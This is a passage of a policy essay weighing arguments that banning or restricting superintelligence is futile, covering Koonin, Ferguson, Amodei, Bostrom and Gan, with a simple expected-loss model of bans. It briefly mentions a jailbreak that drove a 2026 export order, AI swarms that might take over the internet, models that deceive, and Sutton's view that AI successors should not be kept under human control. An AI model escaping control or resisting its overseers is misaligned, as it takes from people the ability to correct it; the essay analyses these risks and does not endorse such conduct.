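1. Governments cannot control the development of advanced AI, because the knowledge is public, anyone can copy software, and whoever refuses to obey will carry on building.
2. A rule that cannot achieve its aim imposes costs without any benefit.
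3. Governments should therefore not restrict the development of AI.

American encryption policy in the 1990s shows why the second premise persuades people. The United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, so Netscape made a 128-bit version of its browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. With the right hardware, an attacker could break the weaker version in days. *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics*, a Substack post by guillermopower, points out that criminals used strong encryption anyway, while ordinary people abroad were left with the weak kind.

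People who think regulating AI development is futile disagree widely about whether people could control a superintelligence once it was running, and few of them share Yampolskiy's view that they could not.

### People who would accept a successor

Giulio Prisco's position is closer to Yampolskiy's than most. His Mindplex article *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) replies to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of October 2025. He thinks that giving birth to superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic destiny and duty, and that any attempt to stop it is futile.

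He calls it futile for practical reasons. Investors expect enormous profits, armed forces want an advantage, and no Western leader will risk falling behind. He expects that a Western ban would move the research to China, North Korea, Iran or criminal groups with leaked code, leaving only outlaws with superintelligence. He also recalls the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, after which the leading companies went on releasing more advanced models. But the companies were ignoring a petition, and governments did not want to step in, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if a government had tried.

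Prisco never says that humans will be unable to control superintelligence. He hopes that flesh-and-blood people will stay relevant and that a "good" superintelligence will neutralise the bad ones. He warns that a ban would turn "a manageable risk into an uncontrollable one", and his last fear is of a superintelligence controlled by bad humans, which could not happen if nobody could control it. A month earlier, the same magazine had published *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict human extinction. This optimism is different from Yampolskiy's premise.

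Richard Sutton is a clearer case. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. In his lecture abstract *The future of AI*, he describes AI as perhaps the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, which people should embrace with courage and pride. He has suggested that AI systems may become humanity's "successors", and that it would be unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* His episode of Daniel Faggella's podcast about what should come after humanity was titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place" (Faggella, *Richard Sutton*).

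Sutton opposes most of the measures that advocates of a ban want. The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* lists the examples he gave at a conference in Edmonton: calls for a pause, safety requirements and limits on computing power. He thinks fear drives all of them, and he compared them to restrictions on speech and to tariffs. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reported that he wants "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals deal with each other to their mutual benefit.

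This is mostly a moral objection, since Sutton would presumably dislike central control even if it worked. The inevitability of AI successors does little to support his case, because people can have good reason to postpone something inevitable, as they do with death. Sutton could accept everything Yampolskiy says about the difficulty of control and still want the technology built, because their main disagreement is about whether human control is worth keeping.

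Few people argue this way in public. Prisco admits that those who share his philosophy are not powerful and can play only a minor role. Sutton is unusual in having the same scientific standing as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter that Prisco attacked.

### "You cannot ban math"

A far more common argument is that states cannot stop software and knowledge from spreading. guillermopower's main example is from June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government used its export control powers to order the company to cut off every foreign national. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest in real time, so it shut down both models worldwide.

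The government was worried about a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. More than 100 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter complaining that the order took the models away from defenders. On 28 June, the Chinese company Zhipu AI reported that its latest model came close to Mythos at finding security bugs. Zhipu has usually released its models openly, so anyone might soon be able to download a model with the ability that the government had tried to contain.

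This is a fair example of a rule that reached one company and missed its rival, but a poor one of a state being powerless over software. A single order cut off access to two models worldwide, because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. And guillermopower does not suggest that Zhipu got its model by copying a file. Zhipu developed its own, and the claim about how good it is comes from Zhipu.

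guillermopower's discussion of 3D-printed guns is more revealing. A law could require every printer to carry software that blocks gun parts, but a barrel is a tube, and the trigger of a toy has the same shape as a real one. Even if somebody wrote a good filter, users could delete it, because the most widely used printer software is open source. The only method that would work, guillermopower says, is to regulate the hardware, meaning the nozzles, the control boards and the cheap computers that run them, and this would be catastrophic for manufacturing.

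The same reasoning favours control in the case of AI. Printer parts are cheap and come from everywhere, but the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the most sophisticated chips come almost entirely from Taiwan. He includes the number of advanced chip factories and lithography machines among the main limits on the AI race. A state that cannot ban mathematics may still be able to ration the chips that AI depends on. It is harder to say whether it can ration them tightly enough, and the slogan does not address that question.

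In this argument, "cannot be controlled" refers to the spread of software, whereas Yampolskiy means the AI system itself. Someone could accept all of guillermopower's argument and still expect a superintelligence to be obedient. The two claims overlap only in Anthropic's statement that it suspected no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. guillermopower infers that the government's standard was absurd because it would keep every advanced model off the market. An advocate of a ban could use the same statement to argue that no advanced model should be released.

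In the United States, regulation also faces a legal obstacle. Courts there have treated source code as speech protected by the First Amendment, according to *Why Regulating AI Will be Difficult*, a Washington Examiner article republished by TRAILS. A law against publishing a model's code might therefore fail in court. This limits only one government, and it probably matters less for a law about running a large data centre than for a law about publishing. guillermopower proposes that independent engineers rate each planned rule for feasibility, complexity and side effects before politicians vote on it, and does not ask for an end to regulation, despite the defiant title.

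### People who deny the danger

The most powerful opponents of restricting AI think there is little to fear from it. By contrast, on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked his competitors to slow down together and governments to agree on safety standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

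President Trump called the risks of AI "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump added that robots were not going to take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Huang, whose company would lose sales in a slowdown, has also dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hinder newer rivals, and suggested that AI companies were afraid of lawsuits over cyberattacks. He wrote that he supported a company's decision to slow down if it found its own unreleased models frightening, but that it should stop pretending to need anyone's permission.

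Trump's case against regulation depends on the benefits of leading China and on the belief that the danger is imaginary, not on the claim that regulation is futile. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which assumes that the regulation would work too well. His administration had also shown in June, with the order against Anthropic, that it could stop a company when it wanted to. If he is wrong about the danger, nothing he said in September is a reason to think that rules would fail.

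### Koonin's three problems

Steven Koonin (2026) makes the futility argument much more carefully in *Regulating AI Development*. He is a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy and a fellow of the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He does not object to rules about how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, which he regards as feasible and already under way. But he argues that regulating the development of ever more capable systems faces a verification problem, a self-interest problem and a beneficial applications problem.

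The verification problem is that inspectors would have nothing to inspect. Koonin explains it by placing three technologies on a spectrum of detectability.

| | What outsiders can look for | Koonin's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Enrichment plants, reactors, uranium and plutonium, seismic and atmospheric traces of tests | Inspection works, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded it for periods |
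| **Biological weapons** | Orders for dangerous DNA sequences, large trials on people or animals, a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population | The signs are imperfect but real |
| **Advanced AI** | Nothing equivalent | Governments have the least hold here |

He argues that a data centre for training AI differs from one for advertising or weather forecasting only in degree. The chips are on sale, the methods are in the open literature, and people can copy a trained model in seconds. To an outsider, training a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on rented computers looks like forecasting the weather. Someone can do the work from a bedroom, he says, with just a credit card and a cloud account. He adds that AI is also weakening the controls on biological weapons, because it may help people design sequences that database screening would not detect.

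Much of this is true of small and medium-sized models. Koonin also applies it to frontier systems, but their greater scale may make inspection possible. The largest training runs need far too many chips and too much electricity to be done in a bedroom. Ferguson notes that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in the United States last year, so people living nearby do notice such facilities. They can't tell what the computers inside are doing, and in a secretive state fewer of them would be free to complain. Even so, Koonin's claim that there is no facility to inspect is too strong.

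The second problem he raises is that states sign agreements and then defect once compliance becomes expensive. He points to the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, whose results fell far short of their ambitions. He thinks an AI agreement would be harder to sustain, because a country that held back would lose military power as well as money. Democracies with open research would comply visibly, but no one could check whether authoritarian states did, so a treaty would bind only the countries that least worried its supporters.

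The third problem is that AI does so much good. Most countries that gave up nuclear weapons lost little that their citizens missed. Giving up AI development would mean slower drug discovery, worse cancer diagnosis and lower crop yields, and Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to resist. He doubts that any government could sustain this for long. This is a strong argument against a low limit on all AI training. It is a weaker argument against the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants, which would allow other AI development, unless the best treatments turn out to need a superintelligence.

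Opinion polls are also hard to reconcile with the third problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports a survey in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, which is a reason for some caution about its figures, but Ferguson cites another poll in which 76% of Americans wanted AI regulated. Koonin replies that public hostility is overwhelmingly about how people use AI and how much energy it needs, not about whether America should lead in developing it. But the 64% were answering a question about development. Still, they had not yet had to give anything up for their opinion, and Koonin's prediction is about what happens when they do.

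### Why Koonin still wants rules

Koonin concludes from the first two problems that a comprehensive treaty on AI development would be futile. He also rejects making safety tests a condition for release, because the risks are too broad and the technology changes too fast. He is more favorable to a proposal that officials supervise AI companies as examiners supervise banks. But banks cannot escape supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could escape it by moving abroad or publishing its models.

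He still supports some regulation. He would require AI companies in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a designated government body confidential access to the records. He wants that body to have the power to demand fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. He would also spend public money on defending infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and on interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned and what it will do. He thinks America should try to stay at the frontier of AI because he would rather have open societies there than unaccountable governments.

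Internationally, he recommends narrow treaties on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, AI that helps design biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he calls "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing".

These recommendations are hard to reconcile with Koonin's objections. A company that would leave the country to avoid bank-style supervision might also leave to avoid compulsory documentation. By his own account of verification, a project to design pathogens with AI would be no easier to detect from outside than any other training run. He could answer that states and companies comply with rules that are easy to follow, and that few of them want AI-designed nerve agents. That is sensible, but it implies that how burdensome a rule is and how many people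 want to break it matter more than whether inspectors can detect every violation. By that standard, a treaty confined to superintelligence might work better than he allows, if enough governments came to fear superintelligence.

### Ferguson and the same history

In a paper for the same institution, published the same month, Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between about five American companies and the other between the United States and China, and fears that they will end in human destruction. Koonin notes that he and Ferguson agree on how grave the problem is but differ on the remedy.

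Ferguson wants the leading companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also wants America and China to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to set up a non-proliferation regime, like the one for nuclear weapons, for models as capable as Mythos. The Soviet Union would not discuss arms limits until it had caught up with America, but Ferguson thinks China has a reason to talk now, because it is behind and might fear an American cyberattack.

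He writes that a government regulator could not restrain the AI companies, just as the FBI could not restrain the Mafia in the 1950s and 1960s. But he also notes that trials in the mid-1980s broke up the Mafia's governing commission, so the FBI's weakness lasted only a few decades.

Koonin and Ferguson both draw on the history of nuclear weapons. Koonin concludes that controls slowed the spread of the weapons without preventing it, and did so only where America and its allies kept up the pressure on particular states. Ferguson argues that controls stabilised an arms race, though he says the regime now threatens to unravel. These accounts are compatible, and the two men differ mainly over whether such a partial success is worth attempting again. Ferguson says little about how either country would check on the other, which is Koonin's strongest point against him. In *Artificial Intelligence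 Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also start from the possibility that AI may greatly increase a state's power, which alarms Ferguson, but they oppose arms control.

### What "deregulation" covers

In American politics, people who oppose regulating AI development may want no new rules, a federal law that overrides state rules (pre-emption), or rules that apply only to the use of AI.

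The Trump administration has pursued the first two. In January 2025 it revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight, and in December 2025 it issued an order that sought to pre-empt state laws. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, which Ferguson quotes, asking Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. The framework also says that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites companies to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release. The review is voluntary, and Koonin notes that, under its own terms, the order may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

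If AI development crosses state borders, that is a good reason for a single federal rule instead of fifty state ones. The White House wants to remove the states' rules without replacing them with a federal rule on development, which would leave almost no rules on development. There have been about 370 state AI bills this year, nearly a third of them from legislatures that Republicans control. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million to oppose AI rules.

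Perault (2025), an employee of that firm, gives a standard defence of the third position in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He argues that the law punishes murder whatever the weapon and has no special rules for making hammers. Congress likewise did not regulate the basic protocols of the internet, and courts held people responsible for what they did with them. He thinks that rules on building models would burden small companies, which cannot afford dozens of lawyers, and would do little for victims of fraud. His employer invests in such companies and so has money at stake, but that does not make him wrong about the legal burden on them.

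The idea predates the present administration. In 2024 the programmer Jeremy Howard wrote that the creator of a model can no more ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm than the maker of a web browser can (quoted in Willison 2024). He wanted strict rules for high-risk uses such as healthcare and criminal justice. Such rules can add up to a large programme of regulation. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* highlights the claim that rules based on use sound friendlier to business but often cover far more of the economy. Every hospital, bank and employer uses software, whereas very few companies train frontier models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), propose regulating the large developers as companies, much as American law already treats banks and insurers.

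Rules on use work when a person decides to do something harmful and a court can find that person afterwards. Advocates of a ban worry about a system that acts without anyone's decision, perhaps before any customer has used it. The break-ins of 2026 began inside the companies that were developing or testing the models. Perault's argument may be right about fraud, but rules on use offer little protection against loss of control.

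### From difficult to useless

The first premise of the futility argument could mean that no government can stop every project, or that restriction changes nothing. The conclusion needs the second, stronger claim, but most of the evidence supports only the first. Koonin says that non-proliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. guillermopower takes a 2013 American intelligence memo as an admission that control cannot work. The memo warned that a ban on 3D-printed weapons "may deter, but cannot completely prevent" their production, which means that a ban might still work on some people.

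Even a widely evaded rule could delay superintelligence. Suppose that, without restriction, there is a 20% chance each year that somebody builds one, and that the rule cuts this to 10%. The chance that nobody has built one after ten years rises from about 11% to about 35%, and the average wait doubles from five years to ten. These figures are invented, but the second premise of the futility argument holds only if the rule leaves the yearly chance unchanged.

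Someone who thinks regulation is futile can reply that a single superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, so a rule that stops nine projects in ten has still failed. This objection is fair if the aim is to prevent superintelligence forever, but not if the aim is only to gain time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence but proposes to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes. Its researchers accept the first premise of the futility argument, at least in its weak sense, but reject the conclusion.

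Delay could do harm. Prisco and Koonin both fear that restrictions in the West would give China the lead, and Koonin calls such rules "strategic abdication". Their objection is a prediction about what China would do while American companies waited. It is inconsistent with the claim that the law does nothing, because a law that slowed American companies enough that they lost their lead would have a very large effect.

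## The unstated premises that decide which conclusion follows

Advocates of a ban and people who think regulation is futile both say that nobody can control AI. They reach opposite conclusions because each side relies on other beliefs, most of them about the ban itself, that it seldom states.

| Premise | Case for a ban | Futility argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose control is meant** | People cannot control the system once it runs | Governments cannot control who develops it |
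| **Whether a ban can hold** | Well enough, and for long enough | Hardly at all |
| **What happens if it fails** | The same catastrophe, only later | Something worse, because rivals or criminals build first |
| **What it costs** | Little compared with extinction | Medicine, growth and military strength |
| **How long it must last** | Until someone solves control, or for ever | Longer than any government could keep it up |

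Someone can believe both that nobody can control a superintelligence and that governments cannot fully control AI development, so the disagreement starts with whether a ban would hold. The first claim isn't enough to justify a ban, because a ban that everybody ignored would only add expense. Nor does the second show that governments should leave development alone, since they outlaw burglary even though they cannot fully control it.

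### Ought implies can

Opponents of a ban can put the feasibility point in moral terms by saying that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can" and usually trace it to Immanuel Kant, who held that if the moral law commands people to be better, they must be capable of it. In policy arguments, people mostly use it in reverse, reasoning that someone who cannot do a thing has no duty to do it.

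If no group of governments can guarantee that nobody will ever build a superintelligence, then by Kant's principle that ought implies can, they have no duty to guarantee it. But they may well be able to halve the chance, and the principle does not excuse them from doing so, just as a lifeguard who cannot save every swimmer still has to go after the one she can reach.

The conclusion also depends on what "can" means. When people say that governments cannot agree on a ban, they may mean that chips are too easy to hide, which would be a real inability. Or they may mean that leaders don't want to agree, which is not an excuse. Prisco's remark that no Western leader will risk falling behind describes unwillingness. In an intermediate case, one country could not stop superintelligence alone but several could together. A single country then has no duty to stop it, but it could still have a duty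 to do its share and to press the others to do theirs.

The principle does not excuse developers. If nobody can make a superintelligence safe, no company has a duty to make one safe. But companies still have a duty not to build an unsafe one, and any company can fulfil it by not building a superintelligence.

None of this shows that governments should try a ban. Their duty is to reduce the risk, and a ban might increase it, for instance by holding back careful developers while careless ones carry on in secret.

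### A model of the choice

A simple model illustrates how the premises combine, though nobody has measured the numbers in it. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, and the model uses four quantities.

- u is the chance of catastrophe if a careful developer builds a superintelligence.
- v is the chance of catastrophe if someone who breaks a ban builds one.
- h is the chance that the ban holds.
- c is the cost of the ban on the same scale, so that c = 0.05 means people would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe to avoid that cost.

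Without a ban, the careful developer builds and the expected loss is u. With a ban, society pays c whatever happens. There is also a chance of 1 − h that somebody breaks the ban and builds anyway, so the expected loss is c + (1 − h)v. The ban is better if this sum is smaller than u, which means that

h > 1 − (u − c)/v.

The following thresholds all assume that c = 0.05.

| Belief about building a superintelligence | u | v | The ban is better if h exceeds |
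|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can control it, and catastrophe is certain | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Catastrophe is as likely as not, whoever builds it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| The risk is modest, whoever builds it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| The risk is modest for a careful developer and three times higher for a ban-breaker | 0.1 | 0.3 | 83% |
| The risk is small, whoever builds it | 0.04 | 0.04 | No ban is worth its cost |

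Someone who is certain of catastrophe should support a ban even if it will probably fail. With u = v = 1, even a ban with a 10% chance of holding is better than none. But if h is only 2%, the expected loss with a ban is 0.05 + 0.98 = 1.03, slightly worse than the loss of 1 without it. So the futility argument can succeed even against someone who is certain of catastrophe, but only if the ban is almost useless.

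The futility argument gets stronger as the danger gets smaller. If everyone who builds runs a 10% risk, a ban with a 50% chance of holding is no better than having no ban. Opponents of regulation therefore benefit from saying that the danger is modest, as Trump and Huang do. They weaken their case if they add that nobody could control a superintelligence.

### Worse hands

Many opponents of a ban worry that it would leave superintelligence to worse people. Anthropic has long given a version of this worry as its reason for existing. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

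In the model, this is the belief that v is larger than u. It can be a powerful reason against a ban, and in the table it raises the threshold from 50% to 83%. But it assumes that a developer's care makes a difference. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the careful developer's system escapes just as the reckless one's does, and it no longer matters who builds first. A politician who says that superintelligence is uncontrollable and that America must therefore build it before China is relying on inconsistent premises. He could still worry about what China would do with weaker systems that it *can* control, but those are a different technology from superintelligence.

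Estimates of how much safer a careful developer would be are guesswork, but the AI Futures Project has offered some figures. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the Project's judgement that development at full speed would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. With u = 0.40, v = 0.75 and c = 0.05, a ban must hold with a probability above 53%. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan works out a schedule that puts safety research first and leaves a risk of 8%, if such research is productive enough. Because the careful developer would then be safer, a ban would have to hold with a probability above 96%.

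In the model, the careful developer always gets there first if there is no ban, which is a favorable assumption for that developer. If the careless developer is equally likely to get there first, then with risks of 10% for the careful developer and 30% for the careless one, the expected loss without a ban rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the threshold for the ban falls from 83% to 50%. Anthropic's bet therefore depends on careful companies being in the lead, as well as on their being careful.

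What a ban would give up also depends on the danger. Many of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, such as cures for most diseases, will arrive only if somebody can control it. If nobody can, a ban gives up none of those benefits, only whatever other useful AI it stops. Koonin's point about cancer diagnosis and crop yields concerns this loss, because weaker systems could provide both.

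### If the ban has to last for ever

The best reply to this arithmetic is that the ban might have to last forever. Yampolskiy accepts that a pause until somebody solves control becomes permanent if control is unsolvable, and even a very good ban will probably fail eventually.

Suppose that a ban has a 99% chance of holding each year. It then has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of surviving 50 years, and it lasts 100 years on average. At 95% a year, the chance is 8% and the average is 20 years. The chance that the ban is still in force falls below the 5% required in the model after about 300 years at the 99% rate and about 58 years at the 95% rate, and it approaches zero as the period gets longer.

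This is especially awkward for Yampolskiy. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the premises of an interview in which he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that a guarantee of safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has managed that, but no government has enforced a law for a hundred years without a violation either, so if never failing is an impossible standard for engineers, it is also impossible for police.

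The comparison between enforcing a ban and controlling AI isn't quite fair, because governments get second chances that engineers may not. Breaking a ban takes time, and inspectors who miss a purchase of chips may still find the building that houses them. A single violation is therefore not immediately catastrophic, though it might become so if nobody discovers it before it is complete.

A constant yearly risk is also only an assumption, and Gan gives a reason to expect the risk to rise. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind, with compute still doubling every six months while both obey. A secret project would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring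 extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These dates depend on assumed values and are not forecasts for a real treaty. But the model suggests that a training pause gets more fragile every year if chips keep accumulating, and that limits on chip production would slow this.

Whether a ban's yearly chance of failing rises or falls over time matters more than where it starts. If that chance stays at 1%, the ban has a 61% chance of surviving 50 years, but only about 4% if the yearly chance of failing starts at 1% and doubles every ten years. If it instead halves every ten years, because inspectors learn and companies move into other work, the ban has about an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely. A ban could therefore be permanent, but its advocates have to explain why enforcement would get easier as the technology gets cheaper. Leahy and Alfour's figures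 on training costs suggest it would get harder.

### What the delay is worth

A ban that eventually fails may still be worth having, because it could delay a catastrophe. This benefit doesn't show up in the model, where a catastrophe in 300 years is just as bad as one tomorrow.

A ban that eventually fails still gives people more years to live, even if nothing improves in the meantime. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left, or roughly a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, and that superintelligence would kill everyone as soon as somebody built it. A ban with a 1% yearly chance of failing then gives that person a little under 30 more years on average, and one with a 5% chance gives about 13. Building superintelligence immediately gives none. The gain is greater for anyone who cares about people not yet born, since several generations could live during a ban that lasted a century.

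The figure of 40 years comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which mostly argues the other way. He considers only the interests of people alive today, 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that if a superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching one immediately, with a chance x of killing everybody, would then lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which it is for any x below about 97%. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

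Bostrom then lets people delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years at most. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves so little. But if the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, he finds that the best policy is never to launch. Yampolskiy believes we are in this situation. So Bostrom, who wants superintelligence fairly soon, and Yampolskiy, who wants it banned, could use the same model and differ only in their estimates of the initial risk and of how fast safety improves.

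The 97% is only the level of risk at which average life expectancy breaks even. The calculation counts a 3% chance of 1,400 years as equal to 40 years that people can more or less count on, a trade most people would surely refuse. The calculation also gives no weight to future generations, who would lose everything. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that judging the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, classed the paper as accelerationism, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

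If control is difficult but not impossible, the value of delay depends mainly on what researchers achieve during it. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how sensitive that value is to their productivity. In his scenario, the most capable model starts out about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. If every chip goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes a little over 17. The regulator has 30 months before a rival catches up. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy meets both the ceiling and the deadline, and he acknowledges that nobody has measured this productivity. Someone who thinks control is impossible would put it at zero, in which case research adds nothing to the years of life that a delay provides.

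Other dangers also continue while AI is delayed. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if AI is dangerous compared with everything else. If engineered diseases and other new technologies are worse, delay tends to increase the total risk, because a superintelligence might protect people from them. Ban advocates therefore have another reason to insist that the risk from AI is very high, not merely serious.

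Few advocates of a ban seem to want it to last for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom observes that they appear to favour building a superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help. This plan would be odd if they thought control impossible, but it makes sense if they think control is only beyond people as they are now. The ban would then have an end, however distant, and the objection that it would last for ever loses much of its force.

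### Amodei's refusal to pause

Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts much of what ban advocates say about the danger but rejects their conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

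Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, though never zero. In the model's terms, he believes that u is low, v is higher, h is low and c is high. Each of these beliefs counts against a ban, so it is hard to tell which of them he relies on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. This sets h at 100%, which removes the worry about authoritarian states and leaves only the question of whether giving up the benefits (c) would be worse than the danger of a careful developer's AI (u). Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still oppose a full pause, and wants him to say so.

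The promise to stop shows that Amodei's position depends mostly on safe AI being possible. If he decided that nobody could build it safely, he would no longer have reason to worry about authoritarian states building it first, at least for superintelligence, because they couldn't control it either. He also couldn't expect the benefits, so he would have little reason to oppose a ban, even a leaky one. Mowshowitz fairly objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover that he was wrong. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares to the public eleven days before the essay appeared. A company with that many investors would find it easier to keep such a promise if it had said in advance what evidence would make it stop.

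"Infeasible" is the less convincing half of Amodei's phrase. He wants to slow down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he says pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, without halting training or technical progress. He also wants governments to seek an understanding with China. But a worldwide slowdown requires much the same inspections as a worldwide pause, and perhaps more, since inspectors would have to judge how fast a laboratory is moving and not just whether it has stopped. He could answer that countries give up less under a slowdown and so have less reason to cheat. That is plausible, but it would only make a pause harder than a slowdown, not impossible.

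His case against the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 is better. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thinks that studying their misbehaviour would have taught researchers little about how today's models misbehave. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom reaches a similar view from his own model. For many of its parameter settings, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Both men want the delay to come close to the danger, which is a reasonable aim if people can tell how close they are.

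Häggström doubts that they can. He wants the AI race to stop, and had compared it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that 85 would have been more accurate, because Anthropic promised to wait only 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to help build better ones.

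The numbers support his impatience. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the company is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all of that work stopped for six weeks, the models would still improve nearly 1.8 times as much in a year as before. The metaphor, though, describes a driver alone in the fog, who loses almost nothing by stopping and whose place nobody will take. In the model, that means h is close to 100% and c is close to zero, and Amodei denies both.

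One of Amodei's proposals could turn into the pause he rejects. He wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a version of this in his September essay, where developers must show evidence of specific safety properties at checkpoints before going further. Companies will pass these checkpoints if Amodei is right that AI can be made safe. But no superintelligence will ever pass a sound test if Yampolskiy is right that it can't be controlled, and the checkpoint would then be a ban, so people who disagree about whether control is possible could vote for the same law.

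Regulating AI models case by case requires reliable tests of their dangers. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that this approach is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. If they are right, a checkpoint would let through the models it was supposed to stop.

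### Managing a risk that never reaches zero

Other writers start from the impossibility results but argue for neither a ban nor deregulation. They reason that absolute safety is unattainable and that demanding it wastes time, so society should manage the risk adaptively. They propose several layers of defence, parts that engineers can verify, an explicit limit on the remaining risk, and rules that change as evidence comes in. Großmann takes a similar view, treating AI safety as permanent risk control.

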